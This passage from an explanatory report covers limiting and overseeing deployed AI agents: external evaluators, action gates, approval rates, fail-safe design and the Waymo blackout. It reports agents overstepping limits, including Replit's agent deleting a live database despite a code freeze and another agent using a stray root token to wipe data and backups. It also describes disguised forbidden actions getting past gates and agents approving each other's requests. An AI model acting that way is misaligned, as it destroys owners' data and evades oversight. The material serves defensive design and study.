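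Details of OpenAI's programme come largely from the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Details of METR's access at Anthropic come partly from a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

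| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Systems and records | Close to what Anthropic's own risk team can use, with company computers and workspace | Material selected for each agreed topic; Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and delays; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
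| Disclosing the limits | METR could say in its November reports whether redactions affected its findings | Both can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's programme also varies by evaluator. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but outsiders can't rely on it as an audit.

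Anthropic's terms allow broader conclusions. Someone who can browse a company's systems may come across a problem that nobody thought to put in the scope. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism of the whole OpenAI programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees with bad news about the company from speaking up.

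Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a month and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs. If OpenAI hadn't kept those logs, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule does protect readers from rumours, and any careful auditor would look for a second source.

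OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. One strength of its terms is that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will see them.

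Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Declining payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves another, because OpenAI decides whether to invite the evaluators back. Both companies adopted these arrangements voluntarily, so they can also end them.

Illinois will soon take part of that choice away from developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Illinois should find it much easier than New York City to know whom its law covers, because few companies train such models. It will still need auditors who can judge safety claims, and Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for doing this. An audit of the developer also won't cover what the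 shop has built around the model, such as its payment tool and staff approvals.

### What an audit of Waymo's remote assistance covered

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance, a service through which a driverless car asks a person for advice in an unusual situation while staying in control of its own driving. A month later, a power cut in San Francisco led to more of these requests than the staff could answer promptly. The delays alone do not show that the audit was worthless.

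According to Waymo's announcement, TÜV SÜD examined how the company trains its remote staff and runs the service, and spent several days watching them work. It confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed a best practice from the AVSC, an industry consortium. It also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the documented argument that its cars are safe. It reviewed policies, interviewed staff and checked Waymo's processes against another AVSC best practice and an international standard. These audits resemble certifying a management system more than testing a product. The announcement mentions no test of how many requests the staff could handle at once or how long a car might have to wait.

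The overload therefore doesn't show that TÜV SÜD was wrong about what it examined. An audit of training and procedures can be accurate even if the service has too few people for an emergency. But the announcement was not good evidence that the service would cope with one. TÜV SÜD would deserve a harsher judgment if the best practice required enough staff for a surge and the auditor had failed to check.

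An auditor who visits on ordinary days could miss the problem, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. That makes 100 requests an hour, enough to keep about two people busy. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, the staff receive 6,000 requests an hour, which would take 100 people. Even a test at twice the busiest hour's load, as the EU requires of trading firms, would have fallen far short of that. To find the weakness, an auditor would have had to ask what single event could make all the cars call at once.

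## Limiting what the system can do

The shop can learn how its refund agent behaves from tests, records and audits, but none of them can stop a payment. The shop also needs limits that still hold when the agent does something that never came up in testing.

### Forbidding an action and making it impossible

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, according to *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* by SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded.

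The warnings didn't limit what the agent could do. Replit kept development and live data in a single database, so the access the agent needed for its ordinary work also let it delete customers' records. Within days, Replit announced that it would give apps separate development and live databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default. With that restriction, an agent that ignores every warning can damage only the development data.

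Separating the test environment from the live one isn't always enough to protect live data. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. When its login details didn't match, it searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and the backups, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026). The deletion took nine seconds, and the token was a root token, which carries very broad powers, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A company that deploys an agent therefore has to check what the agent can access, including keys that nobody meant to give it.

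### The available limits

Each of the usual limits stops some failures and lets others through:

| Limit | For the refund agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the permissions the job needs) | It can read orders and propose refunds, but can't edit customer accounts | Misuse of the permissions it has |
| Short-lived credentials | It can open one customer's records for ten minutes | Errors within the ten minutes |
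| Isolated environment | It runs on a machine with no connection to payroll or the website's code | Anything sent over the connections that remain |
| List of permitted targets | Refunds go only to the account that paid for the order | The wrong amount to the right account |
| Cap on amount | €200 per refund | Many refunds just under €200 |
| Cap on rate | €9,000 an hour in total | A slow loss that stays under the cap |
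| Delay | Money leaves two hours after approval | Errors that nobody notices in two hours |

A cap on the size of each refund does little to limit losses without a cap on the total paid per hour. Suppose a faulty update at ten in the evening makes the agent pay €200 on every request, and nobody notices until six in the morning. At 200 requests an hour, the shop loses €320,000. An hourly cap of €9,000 reduces the loss to €72,000. If hitting the cap also switches the agent off until a named employee turns it back on, the loss is €9,000. The shop normally refunds about €6,000 in a busy hour (200 requests at an average of €30), so the cap leaves some room for unusually high refunds.

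Limits also have to hold when one agent delegates work to another. Tallam would give the second agent only those permissions that everyone before it in the chain also holds, so authority can never grow along the chain. Tallam also points out that a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. The refund agent may read a customer's file and send emails, but it shouldn't email the file to a stranger. A gate that checks each action separately would miss this, but one that tracks the session could block outgoing email once the agent has opened confidential records.

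### One refund request at the gate

The shop enforces most of these limits at the action gate, which works only if the agent can't change the gate's software, rules or records. The gate also depends on separation of duties, an old accounting principle that the party proposing a payment can't approve it.

Suppose a customer writes that a €180 lamp arrived broken and asks for the refund to go to a new account ending in 9902. The agent rates the message as credible.

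1. The agent fills in a fixed form with the order number, the amount and the account ending 9902. The form has no field for free text, so a persuasive story can't influence the gate.
2. The gate checks that the agent's credential is valid for this order and hasn't expired.
3. The gate looks up the order itself. The customer paid €180 from an account ending 2206 and has had no refund so far.
4. The account ending 9902 isn't a permitted target, so the gate refuses and returns the reason.
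5. The agent submits the form again with the account ending 2206. The gate checks that €180 is under the €200 cap, is no more than the customer paid, and keeps the hour's total below €9,000.
6. The gate issues an approval that contains a fingerprint of this exact form and works only once.
7. The payment tool recalculates the fingerprint, confirms that nobody has used the approval before, marks it as used, and schedules the payment for two hours later.
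8. The gate and the payment tool each write an entry in the audit trail.

If the gate can't reach the order database in step 3, it refuses and passes the case to staff. Engineers call this failing closed.

The gate can't check whether the lamp was broken, and it depends on the records it reads. If the customer in the March complaint had closed the account but the order database still listed the account, this gate would have approved that refund too. The gate is meant only to keep mistakes small and stop money from going to strangers, so the shop still needs an agent that is usually right.

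### How to test the gate

The shop can't test its gate by running the agent and waiting for it to misbehave. If the agent proposes a forbidden refund once in 10,000 requests, even a 30,000-request trial will use the gate's refusals about three times. The next version of the model may also misbehave in other ways. Testers should write forbidden requests themselves and send them straight to the gate, in a copy of the shop's systems. They then measure three things:

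- the share of forbidden actions that the gate stops before they take effect;
- the share of legitimate actions that it blocks;
- the delay it adds, both typically and in the slowest 1% of cases.

Good test requests are close to the limits set by the rules. The testers might ask for €200.01, or for two refunds of €150 on the same €180 order. They might change the form after approval, use an approval twice, call the payment tool directly without an approval, or delete the gate's rules and see whether it still pays. For each request, they should check whether money moved in the test bank account, because a gate can return "refused" while the payment goes through by another route.

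Repeating a test helps less with the gate than with the agent, because a gate made of fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same form. The 3/p rule also doesn't apply to a few hundred hand-picked requests, because they aren't a random sample. The testers need at least one case for each rule, each route to the payment tool and each way the gate could break.

A random sample does make sense for legitimate actions. The shop could replay 3,000 past refunds that staff had paid correctly through the gate. If the gate blocks 15 of them, or 0.5%, it will block about 200 of the shop's 40,000 monthly requests, and staff will spend roughly 17 hours a month on them.

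### What a gate achieved in one study

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) measured this trade-off for agents that run commands and change files on a Windows computer. In Jing's design, a planner drafts each action, a gate decides whether to approve it, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The 313 test cases included 54 normal tasks and 117 workable attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules by disguising it.

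| Set-up | Disguised actions let through | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate with approvals and audit | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that the operating system enforces. It accounts for the difference between 30.8% and 7.7%, because it restricts where a command can write, however the command is worded.

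For comparison, Jing told three models to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, with no gate. On 59 disguised cases, Claude Opus 5 let through 90%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The models were also inconsistent, and their decisions agreed only 49% to 71% of the time over five runs of the same case at temperature zero.

These figures probably make instructions look worse than they are, because Jing counted every referral to a person as if the person had approved the action. This is a reasonable worst case for a system that nobody watches, but it means a model that asked for approval, as instructed, was counted as letting the action through. The same rule applied to the gate, and on that count 23% of the openly dangerous actions still got through in the final set-up.

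The 7.7% is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from Jing's simulation of how the sandbox would respond. When Jing ran some of the cases on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, or 7.6%. But they were not the cases the simulation had predicted, so the close match is a coincidence. Three of the five deleted files inside the agent's own work folder, and the agent's scratch files made the result of another unclear. Only one was a real escape, in which the agent deleted a file on a different disk. A direct comparison of 88 cases provides better evidence for the sandbox. In that comparison, 45 cases got through only with the sandbox off, and none got through only with it on.

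The 11.1% figure is uncertain too, because it is based on 6 tasks out of 54. The true rate could be between 5% and 22%. Jing traces the refusals to a mismatch between the folders the gate allowed and the folder the sandbox allowed. Some of the refusals should therefore disappear once an organisation gives both the same list.

Running real attacks exposed four programming errors that no design review had caught. In one version, an agent could get a file approved, swap its contents and have the new contents run. In another, an approval worked more than once. A third error made the gate reject every request of certain kinds, so testers who sent only forbidden requests would have given it a perfect score. The tests were also dangerous. In one run without the sandbox, two commands reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

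The added delay grew with the size of the log. A check took 4 to 6 milliseconds with an empty log. With 50,000 entries, just finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing cut that to under 1 millisecond by making the search start from the newest entry. If the refund agent makes eight calls per request, its log will pass 50,000 entries in about five days, so the shop should measure the delay with a full log.

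### People as a limit

Many organisations rely mainly on human approval to limit what an agent can do. Human approval also fails, and organisations can measure how often.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. High approval rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and should be approved.

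Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which uses another language model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

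Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People guarding their own company's data may check more carefully. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from people who have learned that the answer is nearly always yes.

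In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the automated check missed 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could lie between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

This earlier test also shows the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. The check has a quick stage, followed by a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick stage flagged:

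| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If the refund agent made eight calls per request and the false alarms were independent, the quick stage alone would interrupt about half of all requests, and both stages together about 3%. Few shops could accept using the quick stage alone, even though it misses far fewer dangers. A fixed rule such as "no refund above €200" avoids this trade-off, so the shop should use fixed rules wherever it can state them and keep judgement, human or automated, for the rest.

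A second agent isn't a reliable approver either. Jing cites a warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another.

### What Article 14 asks for

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also deliver the system to its deployer in a form that helps the overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

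For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two inattentive people can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, and they worked independently, together they would catch about 25%.

The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and making them aware of automation bias may not raise that share much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In the shop, the context would include how many refunds an employee has to approve per hour, which the agent's provider doesn't control.

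### Choosing what a person should approve

Anthropic's users rejected 3% of Claude's requests to run single commands, but 39% of the plans it presented. The plans may have had more wrong with them, but users probably also gave them more attention, because plans come up less often and contain more to think about.

The shop faces the same choice. Suppose 100 of its 40,000 monthly refunds are wrong, and 60 of those are among the 2,000 riskiest, such as those with large amounts or recently changed accounts. If employees approve all 40,000 and catch 5% of the errors, like the tired testers, they stop five. If they approve only the 2,000 riskiest, they stop more errors if they catch more than five of the 60, or about 8%. They would also have 20 times as long to check each refund.

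The remaining 38,000 refunds can go out without approval, and the shop can check a random sample afterwards. Sampling shows whether errors are becoming more common, but it doesn't prevent them. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a monthly sample of 500 will almost certainly contain at least one error. It has only about a 5% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10,000 refunds. Sampling therefore suits frequent mistakes that the shop can correct later, while approval beforehand is better for actions that are rare, costly and hard to undo. Requiring approval for every action makes sense only when there are few enough for someone to read each one properly.

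The shop can test how well its reviewers catch false refunds by repeating Anthropic's experiment. Each week it would add a few false refunds to the queue, block the payment tool from paying them, and count how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers miss most of them, the shop shouldn't treat their approval as a limit.

### What missing limits cost Knight Capital

Some failures happen too fast for any reviewer to stop. On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty trading. The software responsible contained no AI, but a limit on an agent's actions has to work the same way whatever caused the error.

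*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how a technician missed one server while Knight was installing new code on the eight that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. That server still held old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The old code no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and left Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

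Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account that collected these trades, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. At the average pace of that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The firm relied on people to watch a screen that gave no alerts and didn't display the limits. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

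Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the orders continued, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Earlier that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) already required brokers to have controls that prevent orders above preset credit or capital limits. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. But it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without examining what would happen if the order software itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule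 (SEC, 2013).

### Limits that trading firms must have

The EU regulation that requires trading firms to test for double their highest load also makes them limit each order. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the relevant chapter as retained in UK law, requires firms to block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes, and to cap the number of messages they send. They must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it. If an algorithm repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a rule could have stopped Knight's old code early in the 45 minutes.

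Firms may override a block, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the exception, and a designated person has to authorise it. The shop needs a similar procedure for a customer who really has closed the old account. Otherwise its staff will find an unofficial way to pay that has no controls.

Firms must also have a kill function that immediately cancels any or all of their unexecuted orders. It can't undo completed trades, so it could not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades, only stopped further ones. This is the main argument for the shop's two-hour delay. If an employee notices a fault at noon, a kill function can cancel every refund approved since ten o'clock, whereas with instant payment there would be nothing left to cancel.

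### Do limits make the agent useless?

Every limit in this section also blocks some useful work. An agent that can pay at most €200, to one account and after a two-hour delay, is less helpful to a customer whose €350 washing machine has flooded the kitchen. Tight limits can also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off, presumably because the constant requests annoy people.

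Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reports a related objection from Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft that an agent can't handle unforeseen situations if developers prescribe every step. Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people, but it doesn't script everything else the agent does. Lorica concludes that companies should limit an agent's authority without needlessly restricting how it reasons. The refund agent can carry out the steps of an investigation in any order, as long as the payment passes the gate.

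This answers the complaint about scripts, but it doesn't help the customer with the washing machine. For that, the shop has to raise the cap. SaaStr suggests that agents start with minimal permissions and gain more as they prove reliable. Suppose 800 requests a month are for more than €200. The agent prepares each of these refunds, and an employee decides before seeing the agent's proposal. After 3,000 cases without a severe failure, which would take nearly four months, the shop can rule out a severe failure rate above 1 in 1,000 for these larger refunds. Raising the cap would then add at most about one severe failure a month.

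A clean record under a low cap doesn't fully carry over to a higher one. Fraudsters who ignored an agent that could pay €200 may target one that can pay €500, and none of the 3,000 cases would include them. The shop should therefore repeat its attack tests at the higher cap before adopting it, and go back to the old cap when the supplier changes the model.

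## Failing safely

The gate and the caps can stop a refund, but the shop still has to decide what happens next to the customer, the money and the half-finished case. How much this decision matters depends on what the system does. The refund agent can be down for an afternoon without much harm, but a driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction is itself a hazard.

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a harmless state, usually by stopping. A lift that locks in place when its cable breaks is fail-safe. A fail-operational system keeps working despite the fault, at least until something else can take over, as an airliner does when it loses one engine. Under graceful degradation, a system gives up some functions or speed to keep its most important functions working.

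### Choosing the safe state

Designers can choose between these by comparing how long the function can be unavailable before harm begins with how long the fallback takes to replace it. A customer can wait a day for a refund, and an employee can pick up the case within hours, so the refund agent can simply stop.

Shutting down can be dangerous when software watches hospital patients' readings and warns nurses if someone is getting worse. If a patient can come to harm within two minutes, and nurses need five to notice that the software is down and start checking by hand, the harm could happen before anyone checks. The ward needs a fallback that starts at once, such as a plain alarm that sounds when heart rate or oxygen passes a fixed limit. It also needs a visible warning that the main software is off, because nurses could otherwise take the lack of alerts to mean that patients are stable.

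| Function | Harm from simply stopping | Better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a refund | Little, if the money hasn't left | Payment on hold, case with staff |
| Scoring a loan application | The applicant waits | Case in a loan officer's queue |
| Rebooking a flight | The passenger may have no ticket | Original booking still valid |
| Warning nurses about a patient | Nobody notices the decline | Fixed-limit alarm, with a notice that the main software is off |
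| Driving a car | Collisions, blocked ambulances | Parked out of the way of traffic |

The safe state can also change from moment to moment. A car can stay where it is at the kerb, but in a junction it has to drive clear before it stops.

The engineering body SAE uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith says he has been pushing for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. Under SAE's scheme, a level 4 car handles its own failures within stated conditions, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help in a way that a human driver would not.

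### Ways to fall back

A fallback helps only if it is more dependable than the part that failed. The Simplex pattern achieves this by making the fallback much simpler. A complex controller, which may use machine learning, runs the machine in normal conditions. A plain controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, serves as the fallback. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the plain controller before it is too late for that controller to bring the machine to safety.

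The hard part is switching in time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), whose plain controller can only brake at 4 metres per second squared, needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop, plus 10 metres if the switch takes half a second. The monitor must switch when 60 metres of clear road remain. If it overestimates the distance by 10 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 32 km/h. If the monitor and both controllers depend on the same camera, a dirty lens can make all three fail.

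A fixed rule can handle the easy refund requests, though no plain controller can judge them all. While the agent is down, a small program could pay refunds under €30 for parcels that the warehouse has scanned as returned, and put all other requests in the staff queue. If the rule covers 40% of a busy hour's 200 requests, staff receive the other 120. At five minutes each, that is ten hours of work for every hour of outage, far more than they receive through the handover threshold on a normal day. The shop can accept this backlog because refunds can wait.

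A circuit breaker is software that protects a struggling part of the system from the rest. It counts recent failures and, once they pass a limit, blocks further calls for a while. Then it lets one trial call through and reopens the connection only if that call succeeds. The retries described earlier could turn 200 database lookups an hour into 4,800 calls when traffic doubled. With a breaker that allows one trial every 30 seconds, the failing database would get 120 calls an hour and have a better chance of recovering. But a breaker that counts error messages won't react to wrong replies that look normal, so the shop should also give it other signals, such as a sudden rise in the gate's refusals.

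Rollback means going back to an earlier version of the software or the data. It works only if the earlier version is still safe to run. Knight Capital's engineers removed the new code and activated old code that was no longer safe. The earlier version must also be able to read any records written by the newer one. Rollback can't undo effects outside the system. The shop can restore an earlier version of its agent in minutes, but any wrong refunds already paid will still be in customers' accounts.

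For those, the shop needs compensating actions, which offset the effects of earlier ones, such as reclaiming a payment. Database engineers use the term "saga" for a chain of steps that each have a compensating action. The order of the steps matters. The airline assistant should reserve the new seat, then charge the fare difference, and cancel the old ticket last. If the connection breaks after the charge, the airline can return the money and release the seat, and the passenger still has the original booking. If the assistant cancels the old ticket first, another passenger may buy that seat before anyone can restore the booking.

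### Safe to repeat is not the same as recoverable

Compensation works only if the system knows what it has done, and after a crash or a lost reply it may not. The payment tool may have issued a refund just before the connection broke, so trying again could issue a second one, while giving up could leave the customer without any refund.

The usual remedy is to make the action idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The shop gives each refund a unique key, and the payment tool ignores any key it has already processed. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) tests how much this helps an agent.

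Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases in which an agent had to add an alert, update a support ticket or change a case's status. A test program replayed the responses in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. Some trials ran without faults, while others included a crash, a lost reply or another fault at a chosen moment. The receiving system kept its own record of what had happened.

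The full set-up gave each action a unique key and wrote it in a ledger before starting it. After an interruption, it also did reconciliation, which means checking with the receiving system whether the action had taken effect. If it had, the set-up marked the action complete. If the check was inconclusive, the action stayed open.

In a follow-up test on Linux, the reply was lost or late in every trial:

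| Set-up (100 trials each) | Action carried out more than once | Outcome still unknown | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler set-ups without keys | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Keys and ledger, no reconciliation | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Keys, ledger and reconciliation | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The middle row matters most because keys prevented every duplicate, yet the system never confirmed whether the action had happened. At the shop, no customer would be refunded twice, but nobody could tell a customer who calls whether the refund went through.

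The simpler set-ups avoided duplicates in 34 trials, all of which involved moving a case to a new status. The receiving system allowed that change only from the right previous status, so the second attempt failed. The shop can get similar protection from a payment tool that refunds only orders marked "not yet refunded".

The results are so clean because the mechanisms either work or don't, and because the trials reuse a few cases. They show how recovery works but not how often it will succeed in service. The simpler set-ups had no recovery path, so their zeros in the last column follow from the design. Xu also built the receiving system, which honours the keys and answers queries about them. A real payment provider may do neither, or may delete a key after a day. The shop should ask how long its provider keeps keys and whether staff can look up a payment by its key.

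The full protection cut speed to about a seventh, from about 21 actions a second to 3 on the slower machine. That is still 10,800 an hour, plenty for a shop with 200 requests in its busiest hour. A more awkward problem appeared when Xu made the system fail while saving its evidence. In 75 of 100 such trials the action stayed unresolved, because the system does not mark anything complete without a record. That is sensible for refunds, but a ward alarm should sound even when its log is broken.

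### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer, which normally comes quickly.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service:

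- **From noon:** some signals are out, but the cars have no notable trouble with them.
- **About 3 PM:** Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power.
- **About 5 PM:** requests for confirmation begin to rise far above the usual volume. Answers take longer, and some cars stand waiting at dark junctions.
- **About 5:55 PM:** Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up its efforts to park cars or bring them back.
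- **The next day:** service resumes, except in limited areas still without power.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo's staff or others retrieved the car by hand. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops for congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary traffic, and that it is not always possible to tell afterwards whether a car needed help.

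*Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following days, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if each of the 1,593 long stops happened at a different dark signal, they affected fewer than a quarter of the crossings.

The city's account is harsher than Waymo's. According to a report by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, on a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the blackout. Waymo mentions none of these delays in its filing. It records two occasions when first responders moved a car, and declines to speculate about the responders' experience.

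SFCTA also wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. That figure appears to count stops, not cars, since only 829 cars were in the area and they averaged about two stops each. The two accounts agree better on retrievals. The authority reports at least 63, which is just under 4% of 1,593.

Waymo's 96% figure covers how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drove away would count as a success. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders can't judge whether most stops were brief nuisances or long blockages. They also wouldn't give the ratio of remote staff to cars or a date for increasing capacity.

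The surge that had blocked roads also delayed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to report such problems to Waymo. City officials said one response took almost an hour. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, complained that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

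### How the queue builds up

Waymo hasn't published its staffing, so the following numbers are invented. They show how quickly a help desk can fall behind.

If 800 cars each ask for help six times an hour, they make 4,800 requests an hour. If 70 employees each take 90 seconds per request, each can handle 40 an hour, or 2,800 in total, so the backlog grows by 2,000 requests an hour.

It doesn't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. The queue levels off when the cars still moving ask for exactly as much help as the staff can give:

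6 × (moving cars) = 2,800, so about 467 cars are moving and 333 are waiting

With these numbers, the queue gets most of the way there within half an hour. At that point 42% of the fleet is stopped, and each request takes about seven minutes to reach an employee. The staff are working at full capacity and answering 2,800 requests an hour, so a manager who looks only at output will think the desk is doing well.

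Stopped cars can make matters worse by blocking others, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in pictures from the blackout. If the jams raise the rate from six requests per hour of driving to ten, only 280 cars keep moving and 520 wait. The order in which staff answer requests also matters, because freeing the car at the front of a jam may release five behind it, while freeing the fifth car achieves nothing. Smith suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate.

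The company in this example has three possible remedies. It could employ 120 people instead of 70 to keep up with 4,800 requests an hour, take 333 cars off the road early, or give the cars enough information to halve their requests. Halving them would bring the total to 2,400 an hour, which the 70 employees can handle with no lasting backlog.

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there need less confirmation at dark signals. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let staff act sooner than they did that evening. At the hearing, the company described further training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems.

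These changes address the cause that Waymo identified. They may help less in an event that prompts other kinds of request. If an earthquake left debris on hundreds of streets, for example, a blackout marker wouldn't help a car decide whether to drive round a fallen wall. A more general safeguard would start withdrawing cars whenever the queue passes a set length, whatever the requests are about.

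California has also tightened its rules. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of such an order. The state began this work before the blackout, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the draft went out for comment in April 2025. Neither deadline guarantees a clear road, because a car stuck behind two others can't leave even if the company tells it to promptly.

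### When everything fails together

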